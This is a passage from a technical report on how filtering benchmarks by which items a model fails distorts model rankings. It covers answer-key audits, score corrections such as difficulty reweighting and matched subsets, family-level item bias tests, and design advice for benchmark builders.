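A sample of about 200 items is therefore enough to distinguish a 5% fault rate from a 15% one, but not 15% from 18%. A small kept set needs fewer items because the sample covers more of it. If a very large set would need a sample of n items, a kept set of N items needs about n / (1 + n/N), so 196 becomes about 141 when N is 500. If an audit of n items finds no faults, the true fault rate is probably below 3/n, or 1.5% for 200 items.

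A random sample estimates the error rate but leaves most of the wrong keys in place. If the rate is high enough to matter, someone has to check the rest, and a good place to start is with items where several unrelated models give the same answer and it differs from the key. A model's stated confidence is a weaker clue, since repairing a faulty question raised models' average confidence by only 2 to 11 points. Items picked in these ways should stay out of the error-rate estimate because they are not a random sample.

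To settle a close comparison between two models, it makes sense for the specialists to check every item that only one model solved and a random sample of the items that both failed. Some of the items that both failed may have wrong answer keys, and correcting them could give a point to only one model.

### Scoring against the spread of human answers

For ambiguous items, Phang and colleagues suggest collecting more labels and testing whether a model can predict how people's answers are distributed. Suppose 60% of readers think that a passage supports a statement and 40% think it leaves the matter open. Ordinary accuracy gives full credit for the first answer and none for the second. If the model is instead scored on predicting the distribution, assigning probabilities of 70% and 30% scores better than assigning 100% to the first answer, because it is closer to the human split.

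This avoids forcing a single answer onto an item that doesn't have one, and it lets the benchmark keep items that an audit might remove. But it needs many more labels. With five readers, the standard error on a 60% share is about 22 points, and reducing it to 5 points takes about 100 readers. The model also has to give probabilities instead of a single answer.

The method suits inference tasks like MNLI, where the correct label depends on how people ordinarily understand a sentence. It would work poorly for Humanity's Last Exam, because a vote among people who can't solve a problem doesn't reveal the answer. On TruthfulQA, voters could choose the misconceptions that the benchmark tests for. Specialists need to check the answer keys for both of these benchmarks.

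## Correcting a comparison after the fact

Even with a perfect answer key, a filtered benchmark consists of items that one particular model or panel failed. A reader who has only total scores can do little to correct for this beyond leaving some models out of the comparison. If the data also show which items each model solved, the reader can sometimes estimate scores on the full pool.

### When only total scores exist

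The simplest remedy, which Li recommends, is to list the filter model and its relatives separately from the other models. This requires only the filter model's name, and it removes the comparisons that filtering distorts most. But the remaining models still share errors with the filter model to different degrees, and total scores don't show which share the most.

Results on other benchmarks can suggest whether the separated models are really worse. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, fitted a single capability number to each of 179 models, using 1,324 scores on 38 benchmarks. They also gave each benchmark a difficulty and a slope, and predicted scores with the formula

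score = 1 / (1 + e^(−slope × (capability − difficulty)))

A model should therefore score 50% when its capability equals the benchmark's difficulty. If the filter model's whole family scores lower than predicted on the filtered benchmark and no other family does, the filter is a plausible cause. But the family may also be weak in that subject. Ho and colleagues found that several Claude models scored higher than predicted on SWE-bench Verified, a coding benchmark, and lower than predicted on GeoBench, which involves images. They took this as weak evidence that developers train for different things.

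The capability numbers have to come from benchmarks that did not use the same filter model, or the handicap will already have lowered them. The predictions are also least reliable for new, hard benchmarks. Few models do well on those, and Ho and colleagues think their method overestimates the difficulty as a result.

### Fitting the trend in two pieces

A better prediction is possible if the same models also have scores on an unfiltered test of the same skill. Taori and colleagues predicted models' accuracy on one test from their accuracy on another, and called the difference between the actual and predicted scores "effective robustness". They fitted a single line for most of their tests, but two for ImageNet-A, where the trend bends.

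The invented trend from the section on scaling, in which half of the items follow a common order of difficulty, shows why one line is not enough. Outside models that score 50%, 60%, 70%, 80% and 90% on the full pool score 25%, 30%, 35%, 57% and 78% on the kept set. The best single straight line through these points predicts 45% for the middle model, which scored 35%, so it seems to do 10 points worse than it should. Two lines that meet at the filter model's accuracy, 70%, fit all five points.

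This method removes the part of a score that follows from general ability and the bend. The remainder for each model is a mixture of errors shared with the filter model, real strength or weakness on this kind of item, and luck. The expected score is also only an average over the models used for the fit. If most of those models are related to the filter model, the related models will look normal and the others will look unusually good, so it makes sense to fit the lines only to models unrelated to the filter model.

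### When part of the benchmark is unfiltered

Some releases mark which items never went through the filter, as TruthfulQA's authors did in their paper. A reader can then subtract one lead from the other:

filter's effect on A against B = A's lead on the filtered part − A's lead on the unfiltered part

If A leads B by 2 points on the filtered items and by 6 on the unfiltered ones, the filter seems to have reduced A's lead by 4 points. This estimate assumes that the two parts differ only in the filtering. In MMLU-Pro, for example, the unfiltered questions came from other sources, so the subtraction would combine the effects of the filter and the source.

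It also takes a lot of items. With 400 in each part, scores near 50% and unrelated errors, the standard error of the difference is about 5 points, so an effect of 4 points could easily be chance. With 4,000 in each part, it is about 1.6 points. (Errors that the two models share make these figures somewhat smaller.)

The removed items are even more useful, if the builder released them. As with Ovcharov's exam questions, averaging a model's scores on the kept and removed items, weighted by the number of items in each set, gives its full-pool score, so no further correction is needed.

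### Reweighting by difficulty

If the removed items are unavailable, item-level results for the kept set may still help. Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, argue that a science of AI evaluation needs such results because total scores are too coarse for diagnosing a benchmark's flaws.

Mehrbakhsh, Martínez-Plumed and Hernández-Orallo (2023), in *Adversarial Benchmark Evaluation Rectified by Controlling for Difficulty*, start from the fact that any total score is a weighted average:

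score = sum over difficulty levels of (share of items at that level × accuracy at that level)

Filtering changes the shares of easy and hard questions in a benchmark. If it doesn't change a model's accuracy within each group, we can correct the model's score by weighting those accuracies by the original shares. For example, if the full pool is 70% easy and 30% hard, and the kept set is 20% easy and 80% hard, we weight the model's accuracy on the kept easy questions by 0.7 and its accuracy on the kept hard questions by 0.3.

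| Model | Easy items | Hard items | Kept set | Full pool |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 95% | 50% | 59% | 81.5% |
| Y | 90% | 55% | 62% | 79.5% |

Y leads by 3 points on the kept set, and X leads by 2 on the full pool. The order changes because X is better on easy items and Y is better on hard ones. If one model were better on both, it would lead regardless of the shares of easy and hard items.

The calculation uses the share of items at each difficulty level in the full pool, so someone has to know how difficult the removed items were. They can find out if the builder published difficulty ratings, or if an archive has older models' results on the full pool, even when newer models have been run only on the kept set.

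Mehrbakhsh and colleagues tested the method on three well-known sets of small images. They made a harder version of each set by adding difficult images, and defined difficulty as the average error of a population of earlier models. They then trained two kinds of neural network on each harder version and used the results to predict each network's score on ordinary images. On pictures of clothing, the simpler network scored 57.3% on the harder version. Reweighting predicted that it would score 74.3% on ordinary images, and its actual score was 75.1%.

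In all 12 comparisons where the difficult images were chosen by difficulty alone, the prediction was within 0.8 points of the true value. When equal numbers of difficult images were also chosen from each class, one prediction was 3.8 points too high, because balancing the classes had changed which images represented each difficulty level.

### Why one model's failures break the method

Reweighting requires that, within each difficulty level, the kept items be a random draw from the full pool's items at that level. A filter based on average difficulty across many models can come close to meeting this condition, but one based on a single model's failures can't, at least for that model and models related to it.

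To see why, suppose the pool has 1,400 easy and 600 hard items, and the filter model fails 100 of the easy ones and 400 of the hard ones. The filter keeps those 500 items, which have the same 20-to-80 mix of easy and hard as before. A relative of the filter model also scores 75% on the full pool, but it solves only 50% of the kept easy items and 15% of the kept hard ones.

| Model | Kept set | After reweighting | True full-pool score |
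|---|---|---|---|
| Filter model, recorded answers | 0% | 0% | 75% |
| Relative of the filter model | 22% | 39.5% | 75% |
| X | 59% | 81.5% | 81.5% |

The filter model's recorded answers are wrong at every difficulty level, so its score stays at zero under any reweighting. Reweighting raises the relative's score by 17.5 points but leaves it more than 35 points short, because the kept easy items are not easy for the relative. Reweighting works for X only because, among items of equal difficulty, X's failures are independent of the filter model's. Few real models will meet that condition exactly, so reweighting can also leave the gap between two outside models partly distorted.

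Reweighting also fails if the filter removed every item at some difficulty level, because the remaining items can't be used to measure accuracy at that level. This is probably true of ImageNet-A, which has only the hardest photographs.

The difficulty levels have to come from models outside the comparison. The filter model's answers are useless because they would make every kept item hard. Using the compared models' answers can also distort the comparison, though less obviously. In the kept set of 500 items, Y solves 90 of the 100 easy ones and 220 of the 400 hard ones. If Y's answers help set the levels, four easy items that Y failed might now count as hard, and four hard items that Y solved might count as easy. Y's accuracy would then be 94% on easy items and 54% on hard ones. Its reweighted score would be 82%, which would put it ahead of X if X's accuracies stayed the same.

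Mehrbakhsh and colleagues add that the models used to measure difficulty should rely on techniques older than the filtered benchmark, since its items may have influenced how people built later models.

### Comparing with matched random subsets

If the compared models do have item-level results on the full pool, their full-pool scores need no correction. The results can still show whether the kept set changed the ranking only because it was harder, which was the purpose of Li's matched subsets for MMLU-Pro. He built and used them as follows:

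1. Split the models with no tie to the filter into two halves, with each model line in one half only.
2. Use one half to estimate how hard each question is, from the share of those models that solve it. (He left out weak models, and lines that included a filter model.)
3. Within each subject, sort the questions into eight difficulty levels.
4. Draw 2,000 random subsets of the full pool, each with as many questions per subject and level as the kept set.
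5. Count how many pairs of models from the other half change order on the kept set, and compare this with the counts on the random subsets. Then swap the halves.

He also matched some subsets on which option was correct, because a filter model that tends to choose A will leave fewer items where A is the answer, and other models with the same tendency will lose points. The effect on rankings can be large. Luo and colleagues estimated how much better or worse each model did on BIG-Bench Hard depending on the correct answer, such as "Yes" or option A. When they removed this tendency from the scores, two models that had been 14 correct answers apart out of 5,761 moved hundreds of places in opposite directions. The tendency depends partly on how researchers score the answers, since correct answers formed clearer patterns when models chose an option's letter than when they chose its text.

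If the kept set still changes the order more than the matched subsets do, as it did for descendants of Llama 2 on MMLU-Pro's questions, the matched features do not fully explain the change. The rest could come from the filter or from any other feature the subsets don't match.

The matching is also never exact. Li's matched subsets were still up to about 2 points easier than the real kept set. Errors in the difficulty estimates would push the subsets in that direction, as they did in a well-known case from image recognition. ImageNetV2 was meant to contain new photographs as clear as those in the original test. About ten people judged whether each photograph showed the labelled object, and the two sets were matched on the share who agreed. The reported agreement was 2 points higher for the new photographs.

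In *Identifying Statistical Bias in Dataset Replication*, Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2020) collected 40 new judgments per photograph and found agreement 4.5 points lower for ImageNetV2 than for the original set. Most of the candidate photographs for ImageNetV2 had been less clear than the originals, so a candidate with a high rating was more likely than an original with the same rating to have received it by chance. They compare this to matching a pile of fair coins with a pile of rigged coins that always land heads. After ten flips each, a few fair coins will have landed heads every time, and only new flips can distinguish them from the rigged ones. After they corrected for this error, only 3.6 points of models' 11.7-point drop in accuracy on ImageNetV2 remained unexplained.

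A question drawn from an easy full pool tends to be easier than a kept question with the same estimated difficulty. Using more models to estimate difficulty reduces this error. Checking the match on answers that weren't used to make it also helps.

### Testing for items that favour one family

The last method is to look for individual items that suit one model family better than another. It comes from human testing, where an item shows differential item functioning (DIF) if people of equal ability from different groups have different chances of getting it right. The tutorial *Checking Equity* shows that groups can differ in total score without any item being biased, so comparing total scores is not enough to detect DIF.

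One standard test is the Mantel-Haenszel procedure, which Briggs's *Differential Item Functioning* explains along with others. On a benchmark, it groups models by total score and compares the model families within each group. Suppose that among models scoring 60% to 65%, 30 of 40 Llama descendants solve an item and 16 of 40 Qwen descendants do. The odds of solving it are 30 to 10 for Llama and 16 to 24 for Qwen, which gives an odds ratio of 4.5. The procedure combines these ratios across all the score groups.

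On a filtered benchmark, the total score used to group models should come from unfiltered items. If the filter lowered Llama descendants' scores by 5 points on every kept item, grouping by kept-set score would pair them with weaker Qwen models, and no item would show a difference. With that grouping, the test can find only items on which a family does unusually well or badly compared with the rest of the kept set.

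Zheng and Yang (2026), in *Are Near-Tied LLM Rankings Robust to Family-DIF-Guided Benchmark Recomposition?*, tested how much such items affect rankings. They used public results for five model families on five benchmarks and split the accounts that had published the models into two groups. Using one group's models, they found the items that differed least between families after adjusting for ability. They kept half of the items, weighted to preserve the mix of subjects and difficulty, and scored the other group's models on them. Then they swapped the groups. The table shows how often two models from different families changed order when they started within one point of each other.

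| Benchmark | Changed order on the least family-dependent items | Changed order on matched random items |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Pro | 47.1% | 18.5% |
| BIG-Bench Hard | 42.1% | 25.2% |
| MMLU | 40.7% | 16.3% |
| HellaSwag | 30.9% | 11.4% |
| WinoGrande | 33.8% | 34.7% |

The overall rankings hardly changed, with rank correlations of at least 0.90. In the first four benchmarks, nearly tied models from the same family also changed order about 10 percentage points more often than they did on random items, so differences between families don't explain the whole effect. The size of the effect also depended on how Zheng and Yang adjusted for ability. With another method, the excess over random items in those four benchmarks was 7.5 to 23.1 percentage points instead of 16.9 to 28.6.

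These results don't suggest that filtering was the cause. MMLU was never filtered against a model, yet its excess was almost as large as MMLU-Pro's. WinoGrande was filtered against one and had no excess, although its near-ties were so fragile that a third of them changed order on random items. No model family gained consistently across the benchmarks. To attribute an excess to a filter, one would have to show that items that disadvantage the filter model's family are more common in the kept set than among comparable unfiltered items.

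A family-dependent item isn't necessarily a bad one, either. Briggs calls DIF necessary but not sufficient for bias, and one family may be better at the skill an item tests. Deleting all such items could also remove much of a benchmark. Li reports that Lee, Cho and colleagues found large differences between Llama and Qwen descendants on more than a third of the items in five of six benchmarks. Zheng and Yang say their results do not justify removing items. They instead recommend that anyone reporting a lead of less than a point also show that the lead holds when the mix of items changes.

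## Building a hard benchmark with less distortion

Most of these corrections need data that only the builder has, such as the removed items or the filter model's answers to them. The builder can also prevent some of the distortion, and the first decision is whether to select items at all based on which ones a model fails.

### The dispute over filtering by failure

*Dynabench* (Kiela, Bartolo and colleagues, 2021) makes the fullest case for continually writing test items against the newest model. It describes a web platform, also called Dynabench, where people try to write items that a current model gets wrong and other people get right. Several of the platform's creators had also built ANLI. Kiela and colleagues argue that ordinary benchmarks stop being useful too quickly. Models reached top scores on GLUE, a collection of language tasks, within a year, yet they still failed on simple examples.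 If people keep writing against the newest model, the test gets harder as models improve. The failures also show a model's worst-case behavior, which Kiela and colleagues consider more important than average performance for critical systems.

There is some evidence that this method finds real weaknesses. In Dynabench's hate speech project, trained analysts wrote examples meant to fool a model over four rounds, and the team retrained the model after each round. The final model scored 94% on HateCheck, a separate set of diagnostic tests, and beat the models evaluated in the HateCheck paper.

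Paying people to write examples that fool a model costs more than filtering an existing pool, which only requires running a model on it. Kiela and colleagues put the cost of an ANLI item at about $1.00, including validation, compared with $0.50 for SNLI and $0.64 for MNLI. The cost also rises as models improve, because more attempts fail to fool them. In ANLI's later rounds, fewer than one attempt in ten produced a verified error. Kiela and colleagues hope that such items will justify the price by staying useful for longer. *Dynatask* (Thrush, Tirumala and colleagues, 2022) made collection easier to set up by letting users create a new Dynabench task from a short configuration file.

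In *What Will it Take to Fix Benchmarking in Natural Language Understanding?*, Bowman and Dahl (2021) make the best-known case against filtering by failure. They argue that it rewards models for being different from the filter model, whether or not they are better. A developer could even raise a model's ranking deliberately by avoiding the data that the filter model was trained on. Under the rule for equally accurate models, lowering a 70%-accurate model's error correlation with the filter model from 0.5 to 0.3 would raise its score on the kept set from 35% to 49%, with no gain in ability.

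Bowman and Dahl's other main objection is that filtering removes items that test skills the filter model has already mastered, even if the task depends on those skills, so a later model that lacks one of them loses no points. They would prefer broad, carefully labelled test sets large enough to separate strong models, but they estimate that 500,000 items with ten labels each would cost over $1 million at $15 an hour.

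They want sets this large because small gains in high scores are hard to detect. They say detecting a rise from 98% to 98.1% takes about a hundred times as many items as detecting one from 80% to 81%. A simple calculation for two models with unrelated errors gives a factor of only about 12, because scores near 100% vary less by chance. Filtering doesn't remove the need for a large pool, because dropping items that both models solve doesn't add any that only one of them solves. It only saves the work of running and checking the dropped items.

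### Replies and later evidence

Kiela and colleagues anticipated several of these objections. They recommend testing on every round and on good static test sets, so that models are still tested on old skills. If the items depend too much on one filter model, they suggest using several with different architectures, and they had begun a fourth round of ANLI with two. They concede that nobody can account for models that do not exist yet, and assume that a varied group of good models is a reasonable substitute.

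They also say that ANLI's results did not differ dramatically between models, so dependence on the filter was probably not yet a big problem. This seems to understate the problem, given how far RoBERTa fell behind BERT on rounds 2 and 3.

A later experiment addressed the worry that writers who target one model will produce a narrow set of items. Wallace, Williams and colleagues (2021), in *Analyzing Dynamic Adversarial Training Data in the Limit*, had crowd workers write inference items about ten passages for 20 rounds. One group wrote without a model, another wrote against a fixed RoBERTa, and a third wrote against a RoBERTa retrained after every round. Each group wrote 11,000 items, and the team then trained models on each collection.

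For the first four rounds, the items written without a model were the best training data. After 20 rounds, the model trained on the third group's items made 26% fewer errors than the one trained on items written without a model. The third group's items were also more varied in vocabulary and sentence structure. So writing against a model need not reduce diversity if the model keeps changing and the writing continues for enough rounds.

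Shirali, Abebe and Hardt (2022) are less optimistic about long runs. In *A Theory of Dynamic Benchmarks*, they proved that when data collection and training alternate, performance improves at first but can stall after only three rounds. A more complicated design with a hierarchy of models and datasets guarantees more progress. The stall result doesn't contradict the 20-round experiment, because it shows only that a stall is possible.

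Both studies are about improving models, and a good training set can still be a poor basis for ranking them. Wallace and colleagues compared their three collections on about 1,000 test items that researchers had written without a model in the loop. Filtering by failure works well for finding weaknesses and collecting training data, but for ranking models, Bowman and Dahl's first objection still stands, and the evidence from ANLI and MMLU-Pro supports it.

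Bowman and Dahl do see a place for competitions in which people try to fool each of several systems, and the one that is hardest to fool wins. Every system then faces people looking for its own weaknesses, so the process doesn't put a single filter model at a disadvantage.

### One filter model or a panel

A builder who does filter should normally use a panel of several models. Each extra model requires another run over the full pool, but Li found that the penalty a model takes from its own vote shrinks as the panel grows. The extra loss from having relatives on the panel did not shrink, because larger random panels also contained more relatives. It stayed between 0.25 and 1.26 points on MMLU and between 0.09 and 0.25 on BigCodeBench.

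The natural response is to limit how many seats each model line gets on the panel. In Li's experiment, spreading the votes across model lines reduced the disadvantage of the line that had held half of them, but he did not test whether such a panel gives a better ranking. Someone could test this on BigCodeBench by comparing the ranking from each kind of panel with the ranking on the full pool.

The mildest voting rule removes an item only if every panel member solves it, as in the CritPt v2 subset. This keeps the gaps between members, counted in items, the same if the answers used for filtering are also the ones scored. Models outside the panel gain a little on its members. If the filter removes 400 of 1,000 items and an outside model had solved 390 of those, that model gains 10 items on every member, or 1.7 percentage points on the remaining 600. A benchmark filtered this way is easier than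 one that keeps only the items the whole panel fails.

Builders can also check how much the filtering threshold affects the ranking of models. *Adaptive Generation of Bias-Eliciting Questions for LLMs* (2025) describes a benchmark that keeps only questions whose "fitness" score is high enough. Moving the threshold from 1.25 to 3 in steps of 0.25 hardly changed the ranking. This check is easy and useful, but it can't detect a bias present at every threshold, such as one from the choice of filter models.

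### How many answers to sample

When a filter uses only one answer per item, some items are kept or dropped by luck. *Are Benchmarks Reliable?* (Hu, Liang and colleagues, 2026) studied a related decision, which was whether to flag an item because stronger models did worse on it than weaker ones by more than chance would explain. The study collected 20 answers per item from each of six Qwen3 models. The table shows how often fewer answers led to the same decision about an item.

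| Benchmark | 5 answers | 10 answers | 15 answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA (graduate-level science) | 65% | 81% | 90% |
| MMLU | 82% | 91% | 96% |
| MATH (competition problems) | 94% | 96% | 98% |

These figures make the smaller samples look better than they are, because Hu and colleagues drew those samples from the same 20 answers. Filtering involves a different decision, but the results suggest that five answers can be too few on some benchmarks and plenty on others.

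A builder who can collect eight answers per item could sample one model eight times or eight models once each. Using eight models looks better for ranking, because adding voters reduces the own-vote penalty, whereas requiring more failures from one model increased its handicap in the earlier 1,000-item example. But none of these experiments compared the two options with the same number of answers per item.

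### Filtering with models that will not be ranked

The most direct way to reduce the distortion is to exclude the filter models from the ranking, although the filtering can still lower the scores of related models. The drawback is that the strongest models, which are the most useful for finding hard items, are also the ones people most want to see ranked.

Splitting the models by account, as Zheng and Yang did, also keeps an account's other models out of the selection. But two accounts can publish descendants of the same base model, and Li notes that nobody has tested how much of the filter's effect remains when such related models fall on both sides of the split. A stricter design would keep each model line in one half, as Li did when he estimated difficulty for his matched subsets.

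### Keeping some of the removed items

Kiela and colleagues suggest combining items that fooled a model with ordinary ones, preferably from natural sources. A random sample of the removed items is more useful for correcting scores, because it comes from the same pool and can represent all the removed items when a reader estimates scores on the full pool.

Suppose a builder keeps 2,000 of 10,000 items and also releases a random sample of 400 of the 8,000 removed items. If a model scores 40% on the kept items and 92% on the sample, its estimated score on the full pool is 0.2 × 40% + 0.8 × 92%, or 81.6%. Sampling the removed items adds a standard error of only about 1.1 points. The 400 extra items make the benchmark 20% longer and let readers correct for the filter when scoring any model, including the one used for filtering.

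The two parts need separate labels. If the builder combines the parts into one total, a sampled item counts only as much as a kept one, even though the sampled item represents 20 removed items.

### Expert writing and human review

Experts can write hard items without consulting a model. Wallace and colleagues built their test set this way. Three of them wrote 680 items, and five other researchers wrote 320. They collected 15 crowd labels per item and dropped the 21 items on which nine or fewer workers chose the accepted answer. On a further set of labels, people were right 93.2% of the time.

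This avoids a filter model's influence on the selection, but Bowman and Dahl point out that experts bring their own bias. They tend to write about phenomena their field already studies, and they directly control the test used to evaluate their own systems. Experts who have spent time with a model may also unintentionally target its weaknesses, as TruthfulQA's writers may have done.

Bowman and Dahl prefer to combine experts with crowd workers. Experts can fill gaps in a crowd-written set or correct patterns that give away the answers. For the inference dataset OCNLI, researchers paid workers a bonus for avoiding overused words and constructions. These methods are promising for coverage, but Bowman and Dahl offer no evidence that the methods produce more accurate rankings than filtering.

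Every hard set also needs human review, because filtering raises the share of items with wrong labels. Review removes a larger share of items when people write them against a model. In the 20-round experiment, 63% of the items written against the changing model passed the label check, compared with 70% of those written without a model.

The items Hu and colleagues flagged are a good place to start reviewing. In one grade-school problem, Vince staples 30 reports every 15 minutes from 8 AM to 11 PM. The correct total is 1,800, which the three largest Qwen3 models gave in all 60 attempts. The answer key listed 360 because its author had counted only three hours, and a much smaller model gave that answer in 19 of 20 attempts. Filtering against any of the three largest models would have kept this item, which would then have made the small model look better.

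### SMART filtering

Some methods try to make an existing test shorter or harder without changing the ranking. *Improving Model Evaluation using SMART Filtering of Benchmark Datasets* (2024) uses seven open models from different developers and removes three kinds of items:

- **Easy items.** All seven models answer correctly with more than 80% confidence. A random 10% of these stay in.
- **Leaked items.** All seven choose the correct option with the same confidence when they see only the options.
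- **Similar items.** A program groups items whose text is nearly the same in meaning, and removes half of each group at random.

The researchers applied this to three multiple-choice benchmarks. They used Kendall's tau to compare the rankings of 29 models before and after. Tau is 1 when two rankings agree completely and −1 when they are opposite. They also measured how closely accuracy tracked the models' ratings on Chatbot Arena, a site where people vote for the better of two answers.

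| Benchmark | Items before | Items after | Kendall's tau | Arena correlation before | After | Random subset of the same size |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARC | 3,530 | 1,097 | 0.951 | 0.783 | 0.845 | 0.774 |
| MMLU | 14,042 | 8,000 | 0.978 | 0.764 | 0.776 | 0.767 |
| CommonsenseQA | 1,221 | 802 | 0.965 | 0.666 | 0.660 | 0.659 |

A tau of 0.951 means that about 10 of the 406 pairs of models changed order. The tests also became harder, and the top score on MMLU fell from 84% to 74%. The closer match with Chatbot Arena is convincing only for ARC, because the other two changes are about as small as those from random subsets.

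The stable rankings are encouraging, but they partly follow from the method. At least six of the seven filter models were also ranked, and removing items that they all solve can hardly change their order. Using four filter models instead of seven raised the share of MMLU removed from 43% to about 50%, but this check didn't measure whether the ranking changed. As the Ukrainian exam showed, a model answering correctly without seeing the question doesn't prove leakage. The researchers also tried and failed to remove wrong labels automatically, and they warn that wrong labels may make up a higher share of the remaining items.

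### Choosing items with an older generation

Hu and colleagues tested whether items chosen with one generation of models still work for the next. From each benchmark, they chose 100 items, across a range of difficulty, on which accuracy rises sharply from weaker to stronger models. They made separate subsets using Qwen3, the older Qwen2.5, and a mixed group of Llama, GLM and DeepSeek models, then ranked the six Qwen3 models on each subset.

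Subsets chosen with Qwen2.5 gave nearly the same ranking as the full benchmark on MMLU, GPQA and TriviaQA, with a tau of at least 0.97. On MATH, tau was 0.753, and 0.720 with the mixed group. Near-ties could explain these lower values. In each of two pairs of Qwen3 models, the scores on the full set were within 0.14 points of each other, and swapping only the models within those pairs would give a tau of 0.733.

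The subsets also exaggerated the gaps between models, but considerably less when Hu and colleagues chose the items with models other than the ones being ranked. On GPQA, the gaps between neighbouring models added up to 2.9 times those on the full benchmark when Qwen3 chose the items, and 1.5 times when the mixed group did. On PopQA, a set of factual questions, the figures were 6.1 and 3.3.

This supports filtering with an older generation, at least within a model family. But these rankings contain only Qwen3 models, so they can't show whether choosing items with Qwen2.5 would favour or penalise Qwen models against other developers' models. Hu and colleagues also chose items that separate models, rather than items that one model had failed.

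A high rank correlation is weak evidence that either method preserves rankings. In Zheng and Yang's experiment, only 2.5% to 4.2% of all pairs of models from different families changed order, but near-ties did so far more often. Builders who claim that a shorter test preserves rankings should therefore report separately how often near-ties change order, and compare that rate with the rate for random subsets of the same size.

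### What a release should publish

Li recommends that builders publish enough for someone else to reconstruct the selection, including the panel's members and their lines, the voting rule and how it handles ties, and the panel's result on each item. The problems with MMLU-Pro suggest that builders should also publish the reason for each removal and, where possible, the removed items.

| What to publish | What a reader can do with it |
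|---|---|
| Exact version and line of every filter model | Report those models and their relatives separately |
| Prompt, answers per item, threshold and handling of ties | Repeat the selection |
| Each filter model's result on every candidate item | Replace one voter and see which items change |
| The step that removed each item | Separate the filter's effect from that of human review |
| Whether the answers that voted are also the ones scored | Know whether a member's own vote could have helped it |
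| The removed items, or a random sample of them | Estimate scores on the full pool |

Liu and colleagues give a good example of the first row. For each of the five families on their panel, they list the model used for filtering beside the models they evaluated, and mark the one model that appears in both columns.

The votes are easy to publish, since eight models' results on 10,000 items are 80,000 passes or failures, which fit in about 10 kilobytes. A builder who wants to keep the questions private can publish the votes by item number, without any text. Publishing the removed items is riskier because developers may train on them, and the items would then no longer give a fair estimate of full-pool scores. The builder can keep a random sample of them private and score new models on it along with the kept set.

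Builders also need to check their stated rules against the finished release. Li audited ten widely used benchmarks for search, recommendation and link prediction, none of which depended on a panel of models. In five, he found undocumented restrictions or differences from the stated rule. Only three of the ten had enough published information to establish how the builders had chosen the items. A builder can catch such discrepancies by running the published rule on the published votes and confirming that it returns exactly the released items.
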